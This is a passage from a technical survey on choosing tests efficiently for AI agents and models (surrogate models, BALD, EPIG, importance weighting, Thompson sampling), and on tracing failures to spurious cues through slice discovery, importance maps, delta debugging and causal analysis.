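1. List the candidate scenarios. Theirs were combinations of an object's position, the height of the table and the position of a camera.
2. Run a few of them at random and record how well the agent does.
3. Fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap model that predicts how the agent will do in scenarios not yet run and how uncertain each prediction is.
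4. Rank the remaining candidates with an *acquisition function*, a score for how useful each test would be.
5. Run the candidate with the highest score, add the result to the data and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

At the end, the surrogate supplies a predicted result for every candidate, including the many that nobody ran.

A common surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which treats results in similar scenarios as correlated. In the robot study, the correlation between two scenarios is exp(−r²), where r is the distance between them after the program divides each factor by its own *length scale*. A short length scale means that even small changes in that factor affect the result. The program estimates the length scales from the tests. Each new result shifts the predictions for similar scenarios and makes them more certain, but hardly affects predictions for distant ones. An ensemble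 of neural networks can also serve as the surrogate, with uncertainty measured by the spread of its predictions, much as Gupta and colleagues do when they score training data.

The surrogate has to learn from the tests alone. Liao and colleagues point out that the demonstrations used to train the robot's policy are little help in fitting the surrogate, because they teach the policy to predict movements, while the surrogate has to predict whether the robot will succeed, and especially because they usually contain only successes.

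### Ways to score a candidate

Suppose that a few test drives leave two equally plausible versions of the surrogate. Version 1 describes a car that copies the neighbouring car, and version 2 a car that obeys the traffic light. They predict these probabilities of failure:

| Scenario | Version 1 | Version 2 | Total uncertainty, bits | BALD, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, neighbour brakes | 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0 |
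| Pedestrian at the kerb may jump out | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Green light, neighbour brakes | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The simplest acquisition function picks the scenario with the *largest uncertainty*. Here it cannot choose between the pedestrian and the green light. But both versions agree about the pedestrian, and the remaining uncertainty is noise that more runs would not reduce.

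*BALD*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew which version was right:

BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction).

At the green light, each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. At the kerb it is zero. BALD therefore selects the cue-breaking case. (For a Gaussian process with fixed settings and the same amount of noise everywhere, picking the largest uncertainty about the underlying score gives the same choice as BALD.)

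A high BALD score can still lead to a test that matters little. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, note that BALD takes no account of which inputs the user cares about, so it tends to favour data of limited relevance. Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* or *EPIG*, measures how much a result at x would reveal about the result at a randomly drawn target scenario x*:

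EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y*).

I is the mutual information between the two results y and y*. In the example, a run at one green light with a braking neighbour gives 0.32 bits of information about the result in another scene of the same kind, because both results depend on which version is right. If all the target scenarios are of that kind, EPIG is 0.32 bits. If only one in 1,000 is of that kind, and the versions agree about the rest, EPIG is 0.0003 bits.

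An evaluator looking for spurious cues should therefore give unusual combinations the same weight as common ones in the target set. If the target set reflects ordinary traffic, EPIG will score a test of how the car brakes in rain, which affects many drives, higher than a test of a rare scene that would expose a shortcut.

None of these three scores is designed specifically to find failures. A search for failures would run the scenario with the highest predicted probability of failure, usually while also trying some others to explore.

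The score can also account for the effort of setting up a test. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) chose which robot policy to try on which task by dividing the BALD score by 1 + λc, where c is the effort of switching from the current task and λ sets how much that effort matters. On a test track, this rule would favour doing several runs at one construction site before moving the cones.

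### Correcting the failure rate

A program that selects difficult scenarios will find more failures than ordinary driving would. Evaluators can still estimate the true failure rate if they know how likely the program was to select each scenario.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 scenarios contains 10 that break the cue. The car fails those 10 and passes the other 990, so its true failure rate is 1 per cent. If 50 scenarios are drawn at random, the probability that they include none of the 10, and that the car therefore passes every test, is about 0.6.

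Now suppose a selection rule spends half its draws on the 10 revealing scenarios, and may draw the same one more than once. In 50 runs the evaluator can expect about 25 failures. The raw failure rate is then 50 per cent, which is 50 times too high. *Importance weights* correct it. The weight of a scenario is its probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the selection rule:

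- A cue-breaking scenario has a weight of 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02.
- Any other scenario has a weight of 0.001 / (0.5 / 990) = 1.98.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the number of runs, or 25 × 0.02 / 50 = 1 per cent. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 50 random draws.

The method works because a scenario that the rule draws fifty times as often counts one fiftieth as much. Every scenario in which the agent could fail must have some chance of being drawn, because no weight can correct for a scenario that the rule never draws.

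Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied the idea to machine-learning models whose test data are expensive to label. Labelling an item twice is usually pointless, so their program draws without replacement, which changes the weights. They use an estimator called LURE, which comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021):

estimate = (1/M) × Σ v_m × loss_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

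N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests, and q_m is the probability the program gave to the item it drew at step m. The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If every remaining item is equally likely to be drawn, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and all the weights are 1. They are also 1 if the evaluator tests the whole pool, because there is then no sampling bias to correct.

In the example, half the draws now go to the remaining cue-breaking scenarios. The first failure has a weight of about 0.07 if it comes on the first draw, and the last about 0.03 if it comes on the twentieth. Their average is about 0.05, so ten failures give 10 × 0.05 / 50, again 1 per cent.

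The ideal rule for this purpose draws items in proportion to their expected loss. If an evaluator knew the 10 failing scenarios and drew only from those, each would have a probability of 0.1 and an importance weight of 0.01, and a single run would give an estimate of exactly 1 per cent. In practice, the surrogate has to estimate the expected loss. With good surrogates, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on simpler image datasets and about half as many on a harder one.

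BALD is a poor choice for estimating a failure rate. Kossen and colleagues found that selecting tests with BALD did worse than selecting them by total uncertainty. Failures that happen by chance, such as those with the unpredictable pedestrian, still count towards the rate, even though repeated runs don't improve the surrogate's predictions of them.

Very small selection probabilities can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the surrogate's prediction for one scenario is so confident that the program draws that scenario with a probability of one in a million. If it is drawn and the car fails, its importance weight is 1,000. This one failure adds 1,000 / 50 = 20 to the estimate, giving an impossible failure rate of at least 2,000 per cent. Kossen and colleagues therefore gave every item a minimum probability of selection.

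### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

A surrogate must be trained on examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used failures by weaker versions of the same agent from earlier in its training. They recorded the starting conditions and result of each training episode, then trained a network to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

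In one experiment, the agent drove around simulated race tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. To choose each test, the program drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, across five agents in each experiment:

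| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid control | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and even the same number of random tests would have had a more than 5 per cent chance of finding no failure. The predictor took 70 minutes to train and cut the search from 77 hours to about six minutes.

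A method that used fewer resources was to repeat the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. In humanoid control, it needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions but not all similar ones.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor with importance weights to estimate failure rates. To be 95 per cent sure that an estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These gains are much smaller than those for the search, because a search can stop at one failure, while an accurate estimate has to account for every kind of failure. When each run is partly random, the best rule for estimating the rate is to select each starting condition in proportion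 to its ordinary probability times √f, where f is the agent's probability of failing from that condition. If two conditions are equally common and have failure probabilities of 64 and 1 per cent, the first is selected 8 times as often as the second, rather than 64 times.

The approach assumes that old and new versions fail in related ways. This is plausible for a humanoid that falls when it starts in an awkward position, since a better agent may just fall less often from the same positions. It is less certain for shortcuts. The web-index tag that Yang and colleagues planted triggered needless searches only after training, so a predictor trained on early versions of that agent would have had few examples of the problem. An early version may also rely on a simple cue that later training removes, and the predictor would then choose tests for a shortcut the new version no longer uses.

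Later work has developed the same idea. According to *DreamTest* (2026), a method called INDAGO trains a classifier on an agent's training log and searches for the settings most likely to cause failure. *DreamTest* replaces the classifier with a world model, which simulates the whole episode a setting would produce. A simulated episode could be more useful than a failure probability for finding cues, because an evaluator might see before running the test where the agent would go wrong.

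### Real robot trials

Whether active choice is worthwhile on real hardware depends on how much it saves compared with random choice. To measure this, Liao and colleagues first ran nearly every test case. They trained π0 on three tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and putting a green block into a pot after taking off the lid. They then tested combinations of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions, excluding those that the arm could not reach or where objects overlapped. This took 2,331 runs of about a minute each, or almost 39 hours. The robot received partial credit, for instance for touching the cup without lifting it.

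Because they already had all the results, they could simulate different ways of choosing 100 trials and compare each surrogate's predictions with the full record. They tried six combinations of surrogate and acquisition function. Every active method began with 30 random trials.

Random choice was a strong baseline, but most active methods matched or beat it. They typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match random testing's best accuracy, as measured by the size of the prediction errors. They needed 50 to 65 fewer on a measure that also rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty. Their results also varied less from one replay to the next, which is useful for an evaluator who can run only one round of tests. An ensemble of networks combined with BALD did best overall.

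Saving 20 to 40 trials is modest compared with the multiplicative gains that Uesato and colleagues reported, but Liao and colleagues had a different aim, which was to map performance across all the conditions. With only three factors and fairly smooth changes in performance, 100 random trials already give a reasonable map. They suggest that active choice may help more with more factors or wider ranges. The estimate of the saving also comes from replays that assume the robot's behaviour is repeatable, because it behaved consistently in repeated trials.

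### Cheap tests that guide expensive ones

Evaluators often have a cheap test that resembles the expensive one. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, used open-loop playback of driving recordings to choose scenarios for closed-loop simulation. Their method estimates how badly the car would do in closed-loop tests around a candidate scenario as

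average of (r − βs) over n scenarios + β × average of s over k further scenarios.

Here r is the surrogate's prediction for the closed-loop test and s is the result of the test that needs fewer resources. The factor β depends on how closely r and s are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, β is zero and s has no influence. The method also favours scenarios far from those already tested, and picks each batch from different groups of likely failures.

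The driving experiment had a budget of 170 closed-loop runs, the first 20 chosen at random. The method found failures in about 32 per cent of its runs at one level of severity, while random selection found them in 21 to 23 per cent across the levels. Across all the tasks, which included a walking robot and a robot arm, the method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives.

Open-loop playback contributed little to the driving result. In the regions where the car failed, the playback results had a correlation of about 0.15 with the surrogate's closed-loop predictions, so β was close to zero. This fits the earlier evidence that open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance poorly. An easy-to-run test helped more in another experiment, which paired real street images with synthetic copies to find perception failures. The correlation there was about 0.5.

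The image experiment also shows why the number of failures is a poor measure by itself:

| Method | Failures, share of tests | Severe failures, share of tests | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Exploration only | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| No exploration or grouping | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Full method without the synthetic images | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The average distance between failures measures their variety. The method without exploration found the most failures, but they were the least varied. An evaluator looking for unknown cues would usually prefer ten different failures to thirty versions of one, because different failures may have different causes.

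*FATE-VLA* (2026) applies a similar mixture to robots that follow written instructions. It first chooses scenes that differ as much as possible from those already run. Once it has recorded at least one success and one failure, it trains a surrogate and also favours scenes where the surrogate predicts failure.

### Software agents and language models

A software agent's results on the same task can differ from one run to the next, so the evaluator also has to decide which tasks to run again. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench and 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent. They scored each scenario's impact from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an action the agent could not undo.

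Their main method is *Thompson sampling*. For each scenario, the program keeps a range of plausible failure rates, which narrows as results come in. It draws a random value from each range, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide range, so the program still runs it occasionally. One version also uses features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures in scenarios it has not yet run.

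The table shows how much impact-weighted failure each method found, as a percentage of the most that any selection of the recorded trials could have found:

| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of trials | 24.9 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
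| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

With 50 trials, the best method found 3.5 times as much as equal allocation. It used 2.8 per cent of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2 per cent for equal allocation. But a simple rule that multiplied failure rate by impact did nearly as well.

The result is weaker evidence of finding new problems than the 3.5 suggests. Repeated failures in the same scenario count each time, so a method can score highly by returning to a few tasks that the agent often gets wrong. Failures were also common. The reported costs imply that equal allocation found about 22 in 50 trials and the best method about 44, so much of the advantage came from choosing failures with a high impact score. Favoring high-impact failures would also steer tests away from many cue-breaking cases, since a needless stop at an empty crossing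 does little harm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than safe, and that finding more failures does not necessarily mean learning more about their causes.

Having an expert mark the answers is often the expensive step in testing language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the surrogate, giving it a few marked examples in its prompt without retraining it. On four text-classification tasks, LURE with this surrogate had a median error 32 per cent lower than random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to choose tests for a model with 70 billion.

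In one combination of models and data, the method did badly because of wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 examples with the largest losses and found that 75 per cent were mislabelled. A program that searches for a model's errors will also find errors in the labels or scoring. In a driving simulator, it might keep returning to scenes that are scored incorrectly.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that LURE did not beat random selection when the models wrote out their answers. The surrogate sometimes gave questions that the tested model got wrong a low probability of being selected, and the resulting large weights made the estimates unstable. The earlier result is compatible with this one because Berrada and colleagues had models choose from a few fixed labels.

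Liu and colleagues instead had the surrogate answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They took more questions from groups that were large or had less consistent answers, and chose at random within each group. Every question in a group then has the same weight, which limits how much one surprising failure can change the estimated failure rate. If an evaluator runs 40 of 980 apparently safe scenarios from a pool of 1,000, each failure among them adds about 2.5 percentage points to the estimate. The method needed 15 to 28 per cent fewer marked answers than random selection to reach the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9 per cent.

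### How a surrogate misses a narrow failure region

Suppose a car wrongly brakes at a green light only when the neighbouring car starts to brake between 20 and 22 metres from the line, perhaps because the neighbour's brake lights then appear in a certain part of the camera image. In an earlier test, the neighbour braked at 25 metres and the car correctly drove on. If the surrogate is a Gaussian process with a length scale of 10 metres, the correlation between its values at 21 and 25 metres is exp(−0.4²), or 0.85. That one result, if free of noise, removes about 73 per cent of the surrogate's variance at 21 metres. Passing tests at 15 and 30 metres would reduce the variance further.

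The surrogate then predicts success at 21 metres with high confidence. Scores based on uncertainty and on predicted failure are both low there, so the program tests elsewhere. A series of similar results can also lead the program to estimate a longer length scale, which lowers the surrogate's uncertainty between tests. Running many more scenarios would eventually expose the failure, but the surrogate was meant to avoid running that many.

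A poor description of the scenarios can also hide a failure. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a representation in which distances between scenarios are meaningful. If the description of a construction site omits the cones, the surrogate receives the same input for sites with and without them and treats any difference in results as noise.

A misdirected search can do worse than random selection. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 scenarios cause failures. If the rule spends half its draws on 10 harmless scenarios, 50 draws miss every failure with a probability of about 0.78, compared with 0.6 for random selection. Importance weights keep the estimate correct on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator with only one set of runs and no failures in it will still estimate a failure rate of zero. If one failure appears, the estimate jumps to about 4 per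 cent, although the true rate is 1 per cent.

Most of the methods therefore keep some random selection. Liao and colleagues began with 30 random trials, and Anwar and colleagues chose at random 10 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random testing alongside the guided search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. These precautions protect against a bad surrogate but do not make rare failures easy to find.

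### From a failure to its cause

These studies either searched for failures or estimated scores. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which compares ways of selecting benchmark tasks for AI agents, treats these as distinct goals and measures them separately. Detecting reliance on a spurious cue is a third goal, and none of the experiments included a planted cue to test how quickly a method would expose it. The methods' efficiency gains may not carry over to detecting such reliance.

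For the robot trials, Liao and colleagues collected demonstrations with objects at the bottom left or top right of the table. An object on the left was therefore always near the bottom, and the robot could have learned to judge one coordinate from the other. The tests covered all four quarters, and object position affected performance more than the camera or the table height did. But a map of scores would look the same whether the robot failed at the top left because it used the wrong cue or because it had never practised reaching there.

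A paired test could help separate these explanations. The tester could move an object from the bottom left to the top left and record where the gripper closes, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the robot still reached for the bottom left, it would probably be relying on the old association. Scattered attempts around the object would suggest a lack of practice. Active selection can help by finding the conditions worth examining before the tester spends money on paired tests.

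The loop could also test for a cue directly if each trial were a pair of runs, one with the cue and one without. The surrogate would then predict the cue's effect, such as how much more often the car brakes when its neighbour does, and the program would search for the speeds, weather and streets where that effect is largest or least certain. Each trial would need at least two runs, so 100 runs would cover at most 50 conditions, and fewer once pairs were repeated to account for random variation.

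Alternatively, the versions of the surrogate could represent candidate rules, such as the four rules for the traffic light and the neighbouring car that all fit ordinary traffic. If all four are equally likely and the car follows its rule without error, the two common combinations of light and neighbour have a BALD score of zero. The two rare combinations score one bit each, so the program would choose those. The expert queries of de Haan and colleagues worked on the same principle. Both methods require the relevant cue to be among the candidates.

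## Finding cues that nobody listed

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tesla on autopilot that made an emergency stop because it recognised a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. An engineer listing possible misleading cues would probably not have thought of billboards. Once somebody suspects the picture, they can easily test it by driving the same stretch of road with and without it, but suspecting it in the first place is hard. An evaluator can look for unlisted cues in the agent's failures, the workings of its network or its training data.

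### Hiding features from the agent

The search is simplest for an agent that receives a short list of named inputs instead of a camera image, because a program can treat every input as a possible spurious cue. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) presents such a program for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The program begins with *critical states*, in which the agent expects more future reward than in any state it could reach with its next action. An agent about to cross a traffic light may be in a critical state if crossing correctly earns a reward.

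The program creates *alternative environments* from each critical state by forcing one feature to a new value. For example, it makes the vehicle ahead drive on while the light stays red. N features with M possible values each give N × M environments, so the program keeps only those that start in an unusual state. It scores a state's novelty as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state occurs in the agent's recorded runs. The score must be above 0.9, which leaves only states that the agent visited once or never.

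An agent might fail in such an environment because it relied on a correlation that no longer holds, or because the change made the task impossible. To distinguish these explanations, the program trains a second policy that can work with different subsets of the features, using the switchable network of de Haan and colleagues. It reports causal confusion if

R(agent) ≪ R(policy restricted to subset G) for some G,

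where R is the reward over the next few steps. If the task has become impossible, every restricted policy fails too. If a policy that cannot see what the vehicle ahead is doing stops at the red light and the agent does not, the agent was probably following that vehicle.

Gajcin and Dusparic tried the program in two small grid worlds. In one, a taxi agent relied on a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination. The program found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each drop-off location. In the other, an agent followed the vehicle ahead instead of the traffic light. The program flagged one of two critical states, the one where the vehicle drove through a red light. After the researchers retrained the agents to use the features the program proposed, it flagged no states.

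This test was easy because the researchers had deliberately confused the agents by randomising the destination or the traffic light during training. They also picked the feature subsets by hand, four of 32 for the taxi and three of 64 for the traffic task, and each selection included one that omitted only the misleading feature. They inspected the flagged environments by hand and call the work preliminary. A fully automatic version would still miss some shortcuts. A car's needless stop at an empty crossing may not happen in a critical state, and a camera image has no separate inputs to hide.

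### Grouping failures

With images, an evaluator can start from the model's errors. *Slice discovery* algorithms group similar errors into slices, and a person then looks for what the examples in each slice have in common.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a model often missed an object, such as a train or broccoli. The students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

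| How the researchers chose the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot algorithm | 49% |
| Domino algorithm | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs were correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as the 61 per cent for all descriptions of slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so they can group missed trains in snow into a slice even if the model finds most trains in snow. All three viewers of a slice gave the same description only 25 per cent of the time.

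A correct description of where a model fails doesn't identify the cause. All three people who viewed one group of images wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. The pizza might have misled the model, or the pieces of broccoli might have been small and partly covered. Comparing the model's performance on equally visible pieces on a pizza and on a plate would help to separate these explanations.

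Concept-based methods can come closer to the cause of an error. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first identify named concepts in an image and then use those concepts to choose an answer. It separates errors where the model misidentified a concept from errors where it identified the concepts correctly but their combination was rare. Shortcuts are likely to fail on rare combinations. Because the method needs a list of concepts, it is likely to miss a cue that the list omits.

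Checking slices also takes a lot of human work. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced this work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* by asking a person only about the errors whose group was most uncertain. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 per cent of the available labels.

### Importance maps tested on planted shortcuts

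Input-importance maps estimate how much each word or pixel contributed to a decision. In Pong, these maps misled observers because they showed which objects mattered to the agent but not how it used them. Tests with planted cues show that the maps can also miss a cue or highlight one that the model does not use.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) reports an experiment with two nonsense words in film reviews. Whenever both words appeared, their order determined whether the review counted as positive. The model learned this rule perfectly, so a good method for ranking words by their influence on the model should have put these two first. Gradient L2, the simplest method, did so with a precision of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and 0.31 for Gradient × Input. A method that worked for one model could fail for another, so an evaluator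 facing an unknown cue would not know which ranking to trust.

These precision figures come from a model that relied on the planted words, so they don't measure false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Feature salience*, using pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some models on data with a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, some with it on half of each, and some with no watermark. The first group learned the shortcut, as their probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

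All five importance methods highlighted the watermark in every model, even those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance that area received, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, so a highlighted watermark is very weak evidence that a model relies on it.

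In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. Importance maps could reveal a model's reliance on the tag if the evaluator knew to examine images containing it. They did not reliably reveal this reliance when the evaluator had only images without the tag, and they did poorly on the blur in either case.

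The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median answers for models that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | People not told about possible cues | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an importance map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
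| TCAV, the influence of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty models. TCAV requires the user to specify the concept, so it is more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding a new one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown cues. Comparing models could help find these cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. A watermark that is merely conspicuous should rank highly in every model. It is hard to find a comparison model that did not learn the same unknown cue, although one trained on data from another hospital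 or city might work.

### Reducing a failed drive

An evaluator can also run a failed drive again with parts of the scene removed. Suppose a car stops at a green light in a simulated scene that differs from an uneventful one in six ways. It is raining and dark, the neighbouring car brakes, a van is parked at the kerb, there is a billboard, and a cyclist is waiting on the pavement. None of these is a reason to stop. The evaluator removes one factor at a time and leaves it out if the car still stops:

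| Run | Factor removed | Factors remaining | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | Darkness, neighbour, van, billboard, cyclist | Stops | Leave out |
| 2 | Darkness | Neighbour, van, billboard, cyclist | Drives on | Put back |
| 3 | Neighbour's braking | Darkness, van, billboard, cyclist | Drives on | Put back |
| 4 | Van | Darkness, neighbour, billboard, cyclist | Stops | Leave out |
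| 5 | Billboard | Darkness, neighbour, cyclist | Stops | Leave out |
| 6 | Cyclist | Darkness, neighbour | Stops | Leave out |

After six runs, only darkness and the neighbour's braking remain. Two more runs, one with each factor alone, would confirm that the car needs both to make the mistake. The evaluator now suspects that the car responds to the neighbour's brake lights when they stand out in the dark.

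Daylight alone might not have prevented the stop in the original scene. If brake lights reflecting off the wet road also mislead the car, it would still stop in the rain during the day. The smallest change that would prevent the stop is then to keep the neighbour from braking. Removing both the rain and the darkness, as in run 2, would also prevent it.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) name these two results in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of factors that reproduces the failure when all other factors are removed. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set whose removal from the original scene prevents the failure. In their example, a car controlled by a neural network crashes on a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and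 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the collision, because the car hits that obstacle. Most collisions have an obvious explanation like this, which gives no evidence of misleading cues. Needless stops are easier to interpret because nothing in the scene justifies them.

The size of a change can matter as well as the number of factors. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) weights causes by how large a change it takes to avoid the failure, so moving the neighbouring car half a metre counts as a smaller change than moving it ten metres.

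Somebody still had to list the six factors. To find a cue that nobody suspects, a program can list every difference between a failing scene and a passing one, and remove them in groups. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe a method for this called *delta debugging*, which they developed for ordinary software. It splits the differences into two halves and tests each. If neither half produces the failure, it makes smaller groups, and tests each group alone and then everything except that group. It stops when removing any single remaining difference makes the failure disappear.

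When an 896-line web page crashed a browser, the method reduced the page to one line in 57 tests. In the worst case, n differences require n² + 3n tests, or about a million for 1,000 differences. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, face a similar problem with obstacles on a track. They offer an exhaustive search that always finds an optimal explanation and a faster search that sometimes finds a slightly worse one.

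Random variation can make an irrelevant object look important during a reduction. If the car stops in only 60 per cent of runs, with or without the van, a single run without the van has a 40 per cent chance of suggesting that the van matters. The chance that the car drives on five times in a row is only 1 per cent, so repeated runs largely solve the problem but take longer. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts delta debugging to compare failure rates over repeated runs, and tests the method on lift-control software, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The reduced scenarios often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones, because the reduction had removed some sources of random variation.

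An explanation of a failure in one scene may not apply in others. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts with a failure and some evidence about its cause, then changes the surroundings while trying to preserve that cause. It sorts the new runs into failures with the same cause, different failures and no failure. If the car also stopped beside other braking vehicles on other dark streets, the suspicion would be much stronger.

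### Estimating causes from many tests

An evaluator with records of many drives can estimate which factors matter before removing any. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a program called Causal-Fuzzer. After each simulated drive, the program builds a graph that links the traffic situation to the car's actions and any violations. It then estimates how strongly each surrounding vehicle affected the car, and is more likely to alter the influential ones in the next test.

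On Apollo, Baidu's driving software, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with 42.4 for the best alternative. It needed 32.1 scenarios on average to find the first critical one, compared with 71.5. These results show that it is good at finding failures, but not that it can identify spurious cues, because a vehicle with a large effect on the car may be one the car should react to.

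In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025), the tester draws a graph with an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. A missing arrow means that there should be no direct effect, which the program can test. For example, the model of car should not affect how often the car breaks a traffic rule. The program estimates the effect from existing runs, adjusts for common causes, and reports a problem if the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. A graph with 30 variables has 435 pairs, so this method can find many suspect cues that nobody singled out, but only among the variables in the graph.

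To allow for combinations of factors, the program can fit an equation such as

Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + d.

If Y is how hard the car brakes, X is the neighbour's braking and Z is rain, then c measures how much rain changes the effect of X on Y.

If the records omit a common cause of the suspected factor and the outcome, the tester may still be able to estimate the factor's effect using an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through the factor and has no link to the missing cause. Suppose that raising a simulator setting by one step adds two pedestrians and makes a drive six seconds longer. If the setting affects the driving time only through the pedestrians, and the relationships are linear, each pedestrian adds three seconds.

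### Ranking suspects from the training data

Most agents have too many possible cues to test them all, so the evaluator needs to decide which to test first. One guide is how often a feature occurs with the action in the training data. This frequency can't separate cues from causes, as the planted cue in the MountainCar experiment showed, but an evaluator who knows the causes can exclude them and look at the remaining features. Features that almost never occur without the cause are especially worth testing, because the agent saw few training examples in which relying on them was a mistake.

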